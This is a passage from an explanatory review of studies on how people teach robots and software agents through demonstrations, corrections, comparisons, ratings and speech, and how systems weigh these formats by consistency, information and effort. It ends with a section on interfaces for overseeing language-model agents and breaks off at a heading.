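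People may also tend to use different formats in a similar order. In *Uncovering Patterns in Humans that Teach Robots through Demonstrations and Feedback*, Christofi and Baraka (2024) had 58 people teach a simulated arm three reaching tasks, using a limited number of demonstrations and judgements of the arm's actions. Participants tended to give judgements earlier than demonstrations. They may have wanted to see what the arm got wrong before using up a demonstration. Some algorithms that combine the two work best when demonstrations come first. The researchers also found that gender may influence teaching strategy, but they describe their analysis as preliminary.

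Even people who use the same tool may use it differently. Georgiou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, asked 36 people to score a robot from 1 to 10 as it played the card game Set. The robot had to find three cards out of twelve that formed a set, meaning that each feature (number, shape, colour and fill) was either the same on all three cards or different on all three. It made a fixed series of mistakes before finding each set, so everyone scored the same ones.

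All the participants gave partial credit, but for different things. Nine considered only how many of the three correct cards the robot had picked, seven considered only how many of the four features followed the rules, and the other 20 considered both. Georgiou and colleagues fitted a simple formula to each person's scores. The formulas explained 84% of the variation on average, so participants weren't scoring at random, and the strategies they described in interviews matched their formulas.

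The researchers then used each formula to score millions of simulated boards and trained a separate model on each set of scores. On new boards, the worst model found the correct cards 3.2% of the time and the best found them every time. Lapses in attention can't explain the gap, because the formulas applied each strategy perfectly consistently. Two people could therefore choose the same tool, like it equally and use it just as carefully, but differ greatly in how much they teach the system. People who knew more about machine learning did not have significantly better strategies.

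## Does the format people prefer also teach the system best?

So far, people's preferences have been a poor guide to which format teaches best. Rollout tied for first in the coffee study's vote but did not improve the robot, and minigolf players ranked Guidance highly although it had no measurable link to hits. But both studies were small, and neither shows why one format teaches better than another. That depends on how much the system learns from each answer, how long an answer takes, and how many answers a person will give before losing patience.

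### A common scale for pushes, clicks and sentences

Jeon and colleagues use the term "reward-rational choice" for treating every response as a choice among alternatives. The system needs a rule, which they call a grounding, to translate each alternative into robot behaviour, because a reward function can score a path but not a button press.

An off switch is a simple example. If a person watching the robot does nothing, her choice stands for the path the robot was about to follow. If she presses the switch, her choice stands for the same path up to that moment, after which the robot stays where it is. The system can infer from a press that she probably prefers the robot to stop rather than continue. A push on the robot's arm stands for its path bent smoothly through the point where she moved the arm, with both ends unchanged. A thumbs-down is harder to translate because it stands for the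 path she expected, which the system has to guess.

The noisily rational model then applies to every format, using the reward of the path each answer represents. β can differ between people as well as between formats. One person may click carelessly but steer precisely, while another does the opposite. The model has no term for how much people like a format, so liking can affect what the system learns only by changing their answers or how many they give.

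### What one answer is worth

Information is usually measured in bits, and one bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. Suppose the system is considering two equally likely hypotheses about what a person wants. Option A is better than option B by one unit of reward under the first hypothesis and worse by one unit under the second. The system starts with one bit of uncertainty and asks the person to choose between A and B.

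If her β is 2, she picks the option that suits her with a probability p of about 88%. The uncertainty that remains after her answer is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This comes to 0.53 bits, so her answer carries about 0.47 bits. If her β is 0.5, she picks the suitable option only 62% of the time, and her answer carries about 0.04 bits.

The system needs sixteen of the noisier answers to match one of the better ones, which carries 0.47 bits. Dividing 0.47 by the information in one noisier answer gives a minimum of eleven, but later answers partly repeat earlier ones, so eleven together carry only 0.37 bits.

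A system can also learn more from a noisy person by asking them to choose between options that differ more in reward. Because β multiplies the difference in reward, an answer at β = 0.5 would carry the full 0.47 bits if the options differed by four units instead of one.

### Time and patience

The noisier format may still win if it is quick. Suppose an answer at β = 2 takes a minute and an answer at β = 0.5 takes four seconds. These times are invented, but they show how the comparison works:

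| Answers | Time | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at β = 2 | 60 seconds | 0.47 bits |
| 16 at β = 0.5 | 64 seconds | 0.48 bits |
| 2 at β = 2 | 120 seconds | 0.69 bits |
| 30 at β = 0.5 | 120 seconds | 0.70 bits |

At these speeds the formats are almost tied, and the person's patience decides between them. The number of answers she gives is

answers = the smaller of (time available ÷ time per answer) and (answers before she stops)

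If she tires of the slow format after one answer but would happily click for two minutes, clicking gives more information despite being noisier, at 0.70 bits compared with 0.47. But if clicking bores her and she stops after eleven answers, one slow answer gives more information. Speed matters just as much. If each click took ten seconds, she could fit only twelve into two minutes, and they would give about 0.4 bits in total, however much she enjoyed them.

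Liking a format could also raise β if people pay more attention to a task they enjoy, or lower it if the format encourages them to rush. Most of the experiments described so far fixed the number of answers or ended at a set point, so they can't show when people would have chosen to stop. Jeon and colleagues note that a system choosing what to ask for could weigh the expected information against drawbacks such as the human time required. Ghosal and colleagues left time and mental effort out of their calculations and list both as future work.

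### When a wider choice tells the system less

A demonstration can carry more information than a comparison because the person chooses from many more possible paths. A comparison carries at most one bit, while the ten-step lunar-lander flight, with about a million possible paths, could in principle carry 20.

The advantage of demonstrations depends on how consistently people choose. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were equally consistent in every format. Demonstrations were the most informative format when consistency (β) was high, but comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when it was low. This is because an inconsistent person with a free choice often does something the system can learn very little from.

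The earlier example can show this. Suppose A scores 0.5 under the first hypothesis and −0.5 under the second, and B scores the reverse. There are also twenty cautious options whose scores hardly depend on the hypothesis. Ten score 0.1 under the first and −0.1 under the second, and the other ten score the reverse. A person with a β of 2 who can choose any of the 22 options will choose A or B only about 13% of the time, and her choice will give the system about 0.09 bits of information, on average, about which hypothesis is true. If the system offers her only A and B, her answer will give it 0.47 bits.

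But this assumes the system already knows which two options to offer. If there are ten things she might care about, a comparison that tests only one will often miss what matters, whereas a demonstration gives some information about all ten. Ghosal and colleagues found in a similar toy example that the better format depended on β, on the number of cautious options, and on how many things the person might care about.

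The number of answers matters even when people never make mistakes. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) assumed perfectly consistent teachers and calculated which reward weights each format would rule out. In the coffee example, choosing path A over path B rules out every set of weights in which laptop distance counts for less than a fifth as much as uprightness. A comparison gives only one such limit, but a demonstration gives many because the chosen path has to be at least as good as every alternative.

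In a simulated environment, demonstrations left the fewest possibilities when each format was limited to five answers, but comparisons left the fewest when answers were unlimited. Enough comparisons can establish how any two paths rank, including two bad ones, while demonstrations show only the best. Someone who will answer five questions may therefore need a different format from someone who will answer thousands, even if both like the same one.

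Jeon and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations, where it was best to request demonstrations early on and comparisons later, for fine-tuning. Ghosal and colleagues warn against treating this order as a general rule, because a person who demonstrates badly may teach the system more through comparisons from the start.

### The cost of misjudging consistency

A system needs to know β to use any of this. Ghosal and colleagues estimated it in a calibration phase. They gave the person a known reward function, asked for feedback that fitted it, and then looked for the β that made the person's answers most probable. Their simulated task was a ten-by-ten grid of coloured tiles, where each colour had its own reward and the path ended at a goal in the corner. They used four calibration rewards with five answers for each, then tested the system on a new reward.

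When the simulated people were very inconsistent, a system that estimated β did much better than one that assumed β was 1, and about as well as one that knew the true value. Overestimating β hurt performance far more than underestimating it.

The two-hypothesis example helps explain the difference. Suppose a person's true β is 0.5 but the system assumes 2. She picks the wrong option 38% of the time, and when she does, the system lowers the probability of the correct hypothesis to 12% instead of 38%. Suppose instead that her true β is 2 and the system assumes 0.5. Her answers are usually right, but after each right answer the system is less confident than it should be (62% instead of 88%), so it learns slowly but in the right direction.

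For this reason, Ghosal and colleagues advise erring on the low side when β is uncertain. That advice can fail when the system also chooses the format. In one simulation, people were very consistent in comparisons (β = 10) and very inconsistent in demonstrations (β = 0.1). A system that assumed β = 1 for both underestimated how useful comparisons would be, so it asked for the wrong format and learned less.

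Estimating a single number, β, can also compensate for some mistakes that aren't random. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were both short-sighted and too focused on the most intense moments of a path. They measured regret on a scale where 0 means the system did as well as possible and 1 means it did no better than acting at random. Average regret was 0.37 when the system assumed a β of 1, 0.11 when it estimated β, and 0.05 when it was given people's exact biases. Estimating β did not help with people who were unrealistically optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen next.

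### Seven people on a slippery grid

Ghosal and colleagues then tested the method on seven people. Each participant gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions, which stayed on screen throughout. In the demonstrations, participants steered a marker with the arrow keys while the grid advanced six steps a second. If they didn't press a key in time, the marker kept sliding. In the comparisons, they could take as long as they liked to choose between two paths, and the screen showed how many steps each path spent on each colour.

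The researchers estimated β separately for each person and format, calibrating on the other four rewards. This improved what the system learned from demonstrations (p = .02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = .34), which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was clearest when the system could choose whether to request a demonstration or a comparison (p = .0001).

These results show that estimating β can be useful with real people, but they don't show that comparisons are the better format. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard, while the comparison screen made comparing paths much easier, since participants could multiply the steps by the rewards and add them up. Participants also gave all 25 demonstrations first, so they had already worked with each reward function when they compared paths. The 35 trials came from only seven people, the same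 weakness as in the minigolf correlations.

Taking time into account would favour demonstrations, the harder format here. A path had at most 25 steps, so a demonstration took little more than four seconds once it began, although people could study the rewards for as long as they wanted beforehand. The paper doesn't report how long comparisons took, how much β varied between participants, or which format they preferred.

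### Direct comparisons of what systems learn

*Understanding Human Teaching Modalities in Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Knox, Taylor and Stone, 2011) compared teaching by demonstration with teaching by pressing keys to reward or punish the learner. Sixteen computer-science students used both formats to teach each of two simple tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill.

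Demonstrations produced better results in both tasks, but the advantage almost disappeared when the researchers looked only at the format each student used second. That comparison is weak for the pole task, because 14 of the 16 students gave feedback first after simulated coin tosses decided the order. Partway through, the researchers also began telling students to give feedback more often, and results improved in both formats. Knox and colleagues ran no significance tests and present the work as a pilot.

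The study also compared what the students saw while teaching with what the system had learned. In the hill-driving task, the system consistently drove worse than the students had in their demonstrations. When the students gave feedback, they watched the system drive, and its performance in later tests was close to what they had seen. A person who likes demonstrating because it seems to go well may be judging their own skill at the task instead of the system's.

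Much of the recent work compares formats by simulation. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* tested six formats in ten environments, including walking robots and motorway driving. Other formats often did as well as comparisons or better. Descriptions, which scored groups of similar situations and actions, generally did best, though demonstrations did best in a swimming task. Adding noise hurt ratings and comparisons more than descriptions.

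These simulations can't show which format people should use. The researchers gave every format 10,000 items, regardless of how long a person would take to produce them. The simulated descriptions used the average true reward of each group, which a real person would struggle to supply, and the researchers acknowledge that collecting descriptions is difficult. They also found that a learned reward function could differ considerably from the true one and still lead to good behaviour, so more information about a person's weights doesn't guarantee a proportionally better robot.

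Giving each format the same amount of time is a fairer test. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), participants spent 21 minutes choosing between pairs of behaviours and 21 minutes using an interface that let them explore and compare whole groups. The group interface yielded more judgements with fewer errors, and the systems trained on those judgements earned an average reward of 1,043, compared with 648 for pairs. The group interface did better in seven of ten sessions, but if the two interfaces were equally good, there would still be about a 17% chance of it doing at least that well. Its higher average is also partly due to a few very good results, since it produced the four best systems.

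### A careless answer or a different aim

All these calculations assume that the researchers know what the person is trying to achieve. If they are wrong, a careful person can appear unreliable. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers chose between short clips of simulated behaviour, with the official score displayed above each clip as a tiebreaker. In some comparisons, most of them chose the clip with the lower score because the other looked clumsy or indirect. Estimating β from those choices and the official score would make the volunteers look unreliable, although they may have applied their own standard consistently.

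Similar doubts apply to ratings. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people often gave different ratings to attempts with similar official scores, which a simulated teacher would not do. They may have been inconsistent or noticed differences that the score ignored. Systems trained on their ratings still performed only slightly worse than those trained on simulated ratings.

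Calibration avoids this problem by telling people which reward to pursue, but they are then pursuing somebody else's goal, as in the study by Losey and colleagues. Repeating questions also helps separate carelessness from a different aim, because a careless answer will often change the second time, while an answer based on a different aim should usually stay the same. For example, the card players who scored a robot's attempts at Set followed their own rules closely, even though those rules differed.

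### The same 25 choices in three interfaces

*The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* shows why repeats matter. Each of its 31 participants judged 25 pairs of paths that a robot took past obstacles and a person. They judged each pair in virtual reality, in a video from the person's viewpoint, and in a video from above.

Most participants preferred virtual reality. About 81% ranked it first for usefulness, and 91% ranked it first as the interface they intended to use. They also felt more confident in their judgements in virtual reality than with either video. Rankings for ease of use did not differ significantly.

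Their choices often changed between interfaces:

| Interfaces compared | Same choice |
|---|---|
| Virtual reality and video from above | 69.2% |
| Virtual reality and first-person video | 68.6% |
| Video from above and first-person video | 67.0% |

The study did not repeat any pairs within an interface, so we don't know how often people would have changed their minds anyway. A modest amount of inconsistency could explain the whole result. Someone who chooses the path she prefers 81% of the time, whatever the interface, will make the same choice twice in about 69% of pairs (0.81² + 0.19²). If virtual reality had changed people's judgements in a way that neither video did, we would expect their choices to match most often between the two videos, but they matched slightly less often there than between either video and virtual reality.

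Some evidence suggests that the interface had an effect. When people's choices changed, they tended to prefer shorter, more direct paths on a screen than in virtual reality, even though these sometimes brought the robot closer to the person. Random changes would not favour one direction. But the researchers did not test these differences for significance, because they had not controlled how the paths in each pair differed. Repeating five pairs per interface would have added 15 choices for each participant, or 465 in total, and shown how often people change their choices when the interface stays the same.

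The researchers also trained a robot on the choices from each interface. The one trained on virtual-reality choices kept the greatest average minimum distance from the person, at 1.33 metres, compared with 1.28 for the first-person video and 1.20 for the view from above. The first-person video was the least popular interface, yet its robot had the fewest collisions, at 4.9% of runs against 5.8% for each of the others, though it also took longer routes. The study doesn't show which interface taught the robot best, because the choices themselves were its only measure of how much each participant cared about distance, collisions and speed.

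## How can one system learn from several kinds of feedback?

To accommodate differences between teachers, a designer can let each person choose a feedback format, have the system choose one for her, or have everyone use a single format that carries several kinds of information, such as a push with a spoken explanation. In each case, the system has to turn different kinds of feedback into a single estimate of what the person wants.

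### When the person chooses

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human–Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2024) uses the example of a worker teaching a robot arm to attach a chair leg. She first guides the arm through the whole job. When the robot tries it alone and holds the leg at the wrong angle, she pushes the arm to correct only that part. Later she just watches the robot's attempts and ranks them. The method learns from all three kinds of feedback without needing a list of features. A neural network gives every state of the task a score between −1 and +1, and a path's score is the sum of its states' scores.

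Everything the worker does becomes a statement that one path is better than another. A demonstration contains only one path, so the computer makes others by bending it:

nearby path = demonstrated path + Mλ

λ is a list of random numbers, and M spreads each one along the path so that the result is a smooth detour instead of a jagged line. The system treats her path as the one she chose over each detour, using the noisily rational model with a β of 1. Training adjusts the network's scores to make her choice as probable as possible across all the pairs.

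When a person corrects part of the robot's path, the system learns that the corrected part is better than both what the robot had planned and slightly bent versions of the correction. When a person compares two paths, the system learns only that the chosen path is better than the other, because the better of two poor paths may still be worse than slightly bent versions of itself. The system adds up the training errors from all the feedback formats. Designers can give a format more weight by generating more pairs of paths from it, but Mehta and Losey weighted the formats equally.

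The system trains three networks separately on the same feedback and averages their scores. If the networks rank two paths differently, the feedback so far doesn't determine which is better, so the robot can show the person both paths and ask. An optimiser then finds the path with the highest score. This avoids the trial and error of reinforcement learning, which takes time and may be unsafe when a person is working next to the arm.

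The assumption about nearby paths could mislead the robot when people make small repairs. In the cup example, a teacher who dislikes path B may move it only a little further from the laptop, producing path D. The method correctly learns to score D above B, but it also learns to score D above a path slightly further from the laptop, even though she might have liked that path more. If a distracted teacher's demonstration passes too close to the laptop, the network likewise learns to score that distance above a slightly larger one.

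In simulations with 15 artificial teachers, the robot learned better from two inputs in each of the three formats than from six inputs in one format or three in each of two (p < .05). Six corrections also worked better than six demonstrations. Mehta and Losey attribute this to timing, since the robot updated after every correction but received all the demonstrations at once.

Fifteen people then taught a real robot arm to carry a cup close to the table, keep away from the person, or scoop and pour, with five people per task. Each participant taught four algorithms and gave each one six inputs. The new method received two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons. Two of the other algorithms learned from demonstrations, and the third from two demonstrations and four comparisons. The new method had significantly lower regret than all three when the arm had to keep away from the person,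 and significantly lower regret than two of them in the other tasks. Participants also rated it the best learner.

The study shows that a robot can combine formats, but it doesn't show that people benefit from choosing between them, because every participant gave the new method the same mix of inputs. Participants didn't rate the new method as significantly easier to teach, and how much they liked giving several types of feedback didn't differ significantly between the algorithms. They were more willing to use the new method again than two of its rivals, but not significantly more than the third, which imitated their demonstrations (p = .353). The third was also the only rival that finished as quickly as the new method, in about ten minutes. The other two took more than fifteen, so the ratings may partly reflect waiting time.

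Participants could have corrected only part of the robot's path with the two rival systems that learned from demonstrations. They kept demonstrating the whole task because the robot was still far from getting it right after two demonstrations. In the minigolf study, by contrast, almost nobody gave a demonstration. People may be willing to do the harder work of demonstrating when a small correction clearly won't be enough.

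### When the system chooses

A person who chooses the kind of feedback she prefers to give may not know what the system still needs to learn. *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning* (Callaghan, 2023) describes INQUIRE, a system from Carnegie Mellon University that chooses for itself whether to request a demonstration, a correction, a comparison, or a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

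Before each question, INQUIRE draws a sample of reward weights that fit the answers so far, along with a set of random paths from the robot's starting position. For every question it could ask, it calculates how likely each answer would be under each set of weights. The expected information in the answer is the average, over the sampled weights, of

Σ P(answer | weights) × log₂ [P(answer | weights) / P(answer)]

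The sum runs over the possible answers, and P(answer) is the average probability of an answer across the sampled weights. If every set of weights predicts the same answers, the fraction is always 1, its logarithm is zero, and the question provides no information about the weights. A question is good when different weights confidently predict different answers. For the two hypotheses in the earlier example, with a β of 2, the formula gives the same 0.47 bits. Mehta and Losey use this measure to choose which paths to compare, while INQUIRE also uses it to choose between formats.

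In three of Callaghan's four simulated tasks, INQUIRE requested a demonstration first and then mostly comparisons. In the fourth, which didn't allow demonstrations, it requested 14 to 18 corrections before switching to comparisons. On average, it learned better than systems that used only one format and a system that always requested three demonstrations followed by comparisons. The advantage was clearest when the robot had to make every request from the same starting position, where a second demonstration would largely repeat the first.

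A question can be informative but tiring to answer. INQUIRE can therefore divide a question's expected information by the logarithm of its cost, which Callaghan set at 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. With these costs, the system asked for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down much more often. Because of the logarithm, a demonstration needs only 1.86 times as much expected information as a thumbs-up to be chosen over it (log 20 / log 5), even though its cost is four times as high.

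Callaghan offers these costs as an example and applies them to every teacher. If each teacher had their own costs, disliking a format could affect what the system asks for, which isn't possible with the noisily rational model alone. Suppose the best demonstration would give 0.9 bits, the best comparison 0.55 and the best thumbs-up or thumbs-down 0.35. The table divides these by the natural logarithm of the cost, first with Callaghan's costs and then for two imaginary teachers. Both have a sore shoulder, which raises the cost of a demonstration to 100. The second also hates watching pairs of videos, which raises the cost of a comparison to 40.

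| Costs | Demonstration | Comparison | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | System asks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Callaghan's | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.22 | Demonstration |
| Sore shoulder | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.22 | Comparison |
| Sore shoulder, hates videos | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.22 | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down |

The answers in every row are equally informative, but the system asks for a different format each time. If it used the same estimates of each format's difficulty for everybody, it would ask both teachers with sore shoulders to guide the arm.

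How the system accounts for effort can matter as much as the costs themselves. If it divided information by the cost rather than by the cost's logarithm, it would ask for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in every row. The logarithm also makes the result depend on the units. Multiplying all of Callaghan's costs by ten would leave their proportions unchanged, but the system would then choose a demonstration if it gave only 1.35 times as much information as a thumbs-up.

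The simulated teachers always gave the best available answer, so they couldn't show how well people answer the questions that seem most informative. In a later study in the same thesis, eleven people taught a system to land a simulated spacecraft and to arrange pizza toppings. The system asked ten questions per session, choosing the format expected to yield the most information regardless of the effort it required. Callaghan compared a reward function that learned only feature weights with one that also learned a target value for each feature. The second could represent "about this far", which the reward function in the coffee study could not.

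Both versions learned the pizza task. In the lander task, the version with targets did better, while the version with only weights improved quickly and then got worse. Both switched to comparisons partway through that task, and Callaghan suggests that people's answers to the comparisons may have been hard to learn from. The problem may instead have come from the study limiting the lander to 2,200 stored paths to save time. Simulated sessions with the same limit also went worse.

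The reward function also affected which feedback formats people had to use. In the pizza task, people mostly had to give demonstrations when the reward function had only weights. When it included targets, they started with demonstrations and then mostly gave comparisons. Two people with identical tastes could therefore have to teach the system in different ways because of a technical decision they knew nothing about.

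In eight of the nine pairings of teacher and learner simulated on the pizza task, asking only for demonstrations produced a final result at least as good as letting the system choose the format. Callaghan still advises against using demonstrations alone because of the effort and frustration they may cause. The case for switching formats therefore depends largely on the cost term, which the study with people left out.

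### A push with a sentence

A correction can be ambiguous no matter who chose its format. *QuickLAP*, by Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, reduces the ambiguity by having people speak while they correct. In its main example, a person in a semi-autonomous car turns the wheel to avoid a traffic cone. This also moves the car away from the centre of its lane, so an algorithm that learns only from the steering will change the weights it gives to both avoiding cones and staying centred. If the person also says "Stay away from the cones", the algorithm can identify which change she wanted.

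A language model receives the sentence, the change in each feature, the current weights and a description of the scene. It first marks which features the sentence is about. It then proposes a change to each weight, called μ, and says how confident it is. The algorithm updates each weight separately:

new weight = old weight + (σ² × ΔΦ + μ) / (Λ × σ² + 1)

ΔΦ is how much the person's steering changed the feature. σ² is the uncertainty about the proposed change, which is small when the sentence is specific. Λ is how strongly the weight resists change, which is low for features the sentence is about and high for the rest.

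Suppose the turn raises the score for distance from the cone by 0.4 and lowers the score for lane-keeping by 0.3. The table shows how the weights would change under invented but plausible settings. For "Stay away from the cones", the cone has μ = 0.8, σ² = 0.1 and Λ = 1, while the lane has μ = 0, σ² = 10 and Λ = 100. For "Be careful", both features have σ² = 10 and Λ = 1, with μ = 0.1 for the cone and μ = 0 for the lane.

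| What the algorithm receives | Change in cone weight | Change in lane weight |
|---|---|---|
| Steering only | +0.40 | −0.30 |
| Steering and "Stay away from the cones" | +0.76 | −0.003 |
| Steering and "Be careful" | +0.37 | −0.27 |

The car learns about cones from the specific sentence, and its lane-keeping stays almost unchanged. With the vague sentence, it learns roughly what it would have learned from the steering alone. In the coffee study, the robot named the feature and the person responded with a movement, whereas here the person supplies both. In each case, the algorithm uses the name to identify which part of the movement to learn from.

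Abi Nader and colleagues tested the method with 15 non-experts using a simulator with a real steering wheel. They compared it with a steering-only algorithm and a language-only algorithm, which left the steering out of the update but still gave its language model the feature changes that resulted from the steering. The full method had an average error of 0.46, compared with 0.58 for steering only and 0.57 for language only, and both differences were significant. Participants also preferred the full method, giving it an average rank of 2.53 on a scale where 3 is the favourite, compared with 1.67 for steering only and 1.80 for language only.

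Participants preferred the method that learned best, but this does not show that they preferred its feedback format. They gave the same kind of input in every condition, so they were ranking how the car used it. Some might have preferred to steer without speaking. Participants found the full method significantly more understandable and collaborative than steering only, but not significantly easier to use. Abi Nader and colleagues attribute the lack of a significant difference in ease of use to the identical way of giving feedback.

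The study also shows why speech alone may not be enough. In simulations, language alone did about as well as the full method, because the simulated sentences closely matched the robot's features. But real people said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond to any single feature. One person told the car to stay away from an obstacle while steering towards it, and another said "coin" instead of "cone". According to the researchers, the full method coped with both mistakes. Speech is also slow for a moving car, since recording, transcribing and interpreting a sentence took about three to six seconds.

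### Can one rich format suit everybody?

In *Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations*, Kim, He and colleagues (2025) use speech and movement for the whole exchange. Twenty competitive soccer players with no programming background each wore a mixed-reality headset and acted out a tactic among virtual teammates and opponents while explaining it aloud. One tactic was to lure a defender to the side of the field, receive a pass, and then shoot or pass back depending on how the defender reacted.

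A model used frames from the recording and a transcript with the player's actions inserted at the right moments to write a program that reproduced the tactic. The system showed players a flow chart of its decisions, so they never had to read the code. An avatar then carried out the tactic and explained each step. To correct a mistake, the player could click on part of the chart or mark a spot on the field and say what was wrong.

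Each player gave two narrated demonstrations of one assigned tactic. They could then give one round of feedback on the chart and one on the avatar's performance. They scored the program against a list of requirements before and after their feedback, and the corrected programs matched their intentions better. Players also reported that teaching and correcting were easy.

If one format is easy for nearly everybody, designers may have less reason to offer a choice. This is a fair challenge to Merker and colleagues' conclusion, based on participants' comments, that no single form of feedback works for everyone. But people can find several formats easy and still prefer one. The study tested only one format, so the players couldn't say whether they would have preferred to teach a tactic by silent demonstration, by speech alone, or by choosing between two performances.

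This format also gives players several choices. A player who thinks in rules can study the flow chart, while one who wants to see the robot's own attempt, like P6 and P7, can wait for the avatar. Either player can point, talk or do both. The study may therefore support offering several formats, provided people don't have to decide between them in advance. It doesn't show that a single narrow format suits everybody.

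Who took part also matters. Kim and colleagues recruited people who already knew soccer well, and each player read the list of requirements before teaching. Someone who has spent years discussing tactics with teammates probably finds it natural to describe one aloud. Explaining in words how to guide a heavy arm around a laptop may be much harder, and the researchers say their system can't learn fine motor skills such as grasping. In a smaller test, all three participants successfully used the system to teach a robot to help a person package a box, but that task also consisted of a few easily named actions.

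### What offering a choice costs

People have to learn every format before they can choose sensibly among them. Players in the soccer study needed a tutorial video and hands-on practice to learn one combined format, all in an hour-long session. Teaching people seven separate tools, as in the minigolf study, probably takes longer.

People may also give feedback in an order that doesn't suit the algorithm. Mehta and Losey write that the type and order of feedback are up to the teacher, but their published pseudocode accepts a demonstration only in the first round. Their default order is demonstrations, then corrections, then comparisons, based on an earlier proof that feedback the person volunteers should come before answers the robot requests. Participants in Christofi and Baraka's study tended to judge first and demonstrate later. Letting people choose the order may therefore make learning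 less efficient.

Different kinds of feedback may also conflict. Mehta and Losey give the example of someone who can't reach the far side of a table. All her demonstrations stop short of the goal, but she can still compare two paths that reach it, so her demonstrations suggest one goal and her comparisons another. Collecting more demonstrations would make the robot more confident in the wrong goal because, unlike a random slip, this error is the same every time. Lowering β for her demonstrations would give them less weight, but it wouldn't show that she meant to reach further. Mehta and Losey hope that a future system could identify which kinds of feedback are biased for a given person and rely on the others.

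Estimating a separate β for each format also takes time. Callaghan used the same value for all four formats and left separate estimates to future work. With 20 calibration answers per format, as in the study by Ghosal and colleagues, a person would have to give 80 answers before she started teaching the robot her own task. Mehta and Losey's whole teaching session, by comparison, used six inputs. A system could start with average values from earlier users and adjust them as each new person teaches, but someone unusually consistent or inconsistent would get the worst results at the beginning, when she is still deciding which format she likes.

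## What follows for interfaces that oversee language models and software agents?

People can correct language models and software agents in several ways too. An agent here means a language model with tools that let it act, for example by running code, booking a flight or sending an email. Suppose an accountant asks an agent to write a program that totals her company's monthly sales, but doesn't say whether to subtract refunds. Refunds are then an underspecified feature, like the laptop in the coffee study.

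Each of the three requests in that study has a rough counterpart:

| Request in the coffee study | Counterpart for an agent | What the accountant could give back |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation (name the uncertain feature) | "Should I subtract refunds?" | A sentence |
| Rollout (show the current path) | A plan, a draft or a proposed code change | An edit |
| Unguided (ask for a demonstration) | A request for an example | Her own version of the program |

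The comparison is an inference, because none of the studies below tests whether somebody who likes repairing a robot's path also likes editing drafts. One difference probably favours the explanation, since the accountant can answer a question about refunds with "yes", whereas P11 disliked having to turn the robot's words into an informative movement.

### When the person can't do the task

Everyone in the coffee study could carry a mug across a table, but an accountant who doesn't code can't demonstrate how to write a program, and she may not be able to read a code change well enough to correct it. She may still know exactly how refunds should affect the total.

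That kind of knowledge seems to help a lot. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs achieved what they wanted, with evidence such as passing tests, 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs.

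Knowing little about the task's subject was a bigger handicap. Novices reached this standard in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. However, a Claude model rated both expertise and success from the transcripts, and one sign of expertise it used was that the user tended to correct Claude rather than the other way round. Some of the link between expertise and successful steering therefore comes from how expertise was measured.

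For the accountant, the best substitute for a demonstration may be a worked example at the level she understands, such as three invoices, one of them refunded, with the correct total. The agent can test its program against that example. Someone who knows neither programming nor accounting can't supply such an example, and showing them the plan won't help. They need another reviewer or an independent check.

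### Editing the plan or checking the steps

A plan is also a weaker guide to behaviour than a rollout. A rollout shows the robot's actual movement, but a plan only describes the agent's planned actions, and the agent can still make mistakes in carrying them out. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) compared intervening in the plan with intervening during execution. Its 248 online participants used an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation. Some could edit the plan, some could check each step as the agent reached it, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. Those who checked steps could approve the agent's proposed action, comment on it, or pick another action from a list and fill in the details.

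The table shows how often the agent completed three of the tasks correctly, along with the average for all six.

| Task | Neither | Checking steps | Editing the plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Change an alarm (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Plan a trip to Japan (correct plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

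The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step. People who only checked steps couldn't fix this, but a few who edited the plan did. The alarm plan needed no fixing, and editing it made the outcome worse. In the travel task, the agent had a good plan but often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, so checking the steps helped. These effects were significant within each task, but the differences averaged across tasks were not.

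Success therefore depended on whether people could intervene where the fault was. People were bad at recognising faulty plans. In the three tasks with flawed plans, 79% to 97% of those who couldn't edit the plan trusted it to produce the right outcome. Those who could edit it were no better at judging when to trust it. Getting involved at both stages also made the work more demanding.

When participants changed a step, they specified the action themselves 445 times and commented in words 254 times. They may have preferred choosing an action to describing what they wanted, or they may have wanted to avoid an extra check. The agent carried out a specified action immediately, but it responded to a comment with another attempt that the person had to check.

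The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is several generations old, so its error rates don't apply to current agents. As agents improve, more of their plans will need no editing, so the harm from editing correct plans could become more common. The study measured whether each task came out right, not whether the agent learned anything. A comment changed what the agent did at that step, unlike a correction that updates a reward function.

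An interface can let people both edit and comment. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He and Zhang, 2026) presents a tool that lets people describe a change to a plan or edit its structure directly, and apply the change to one part or the whole. Participants mixed these methods, balancing effort, control and risk.

### Approving, interrupting and writing rules

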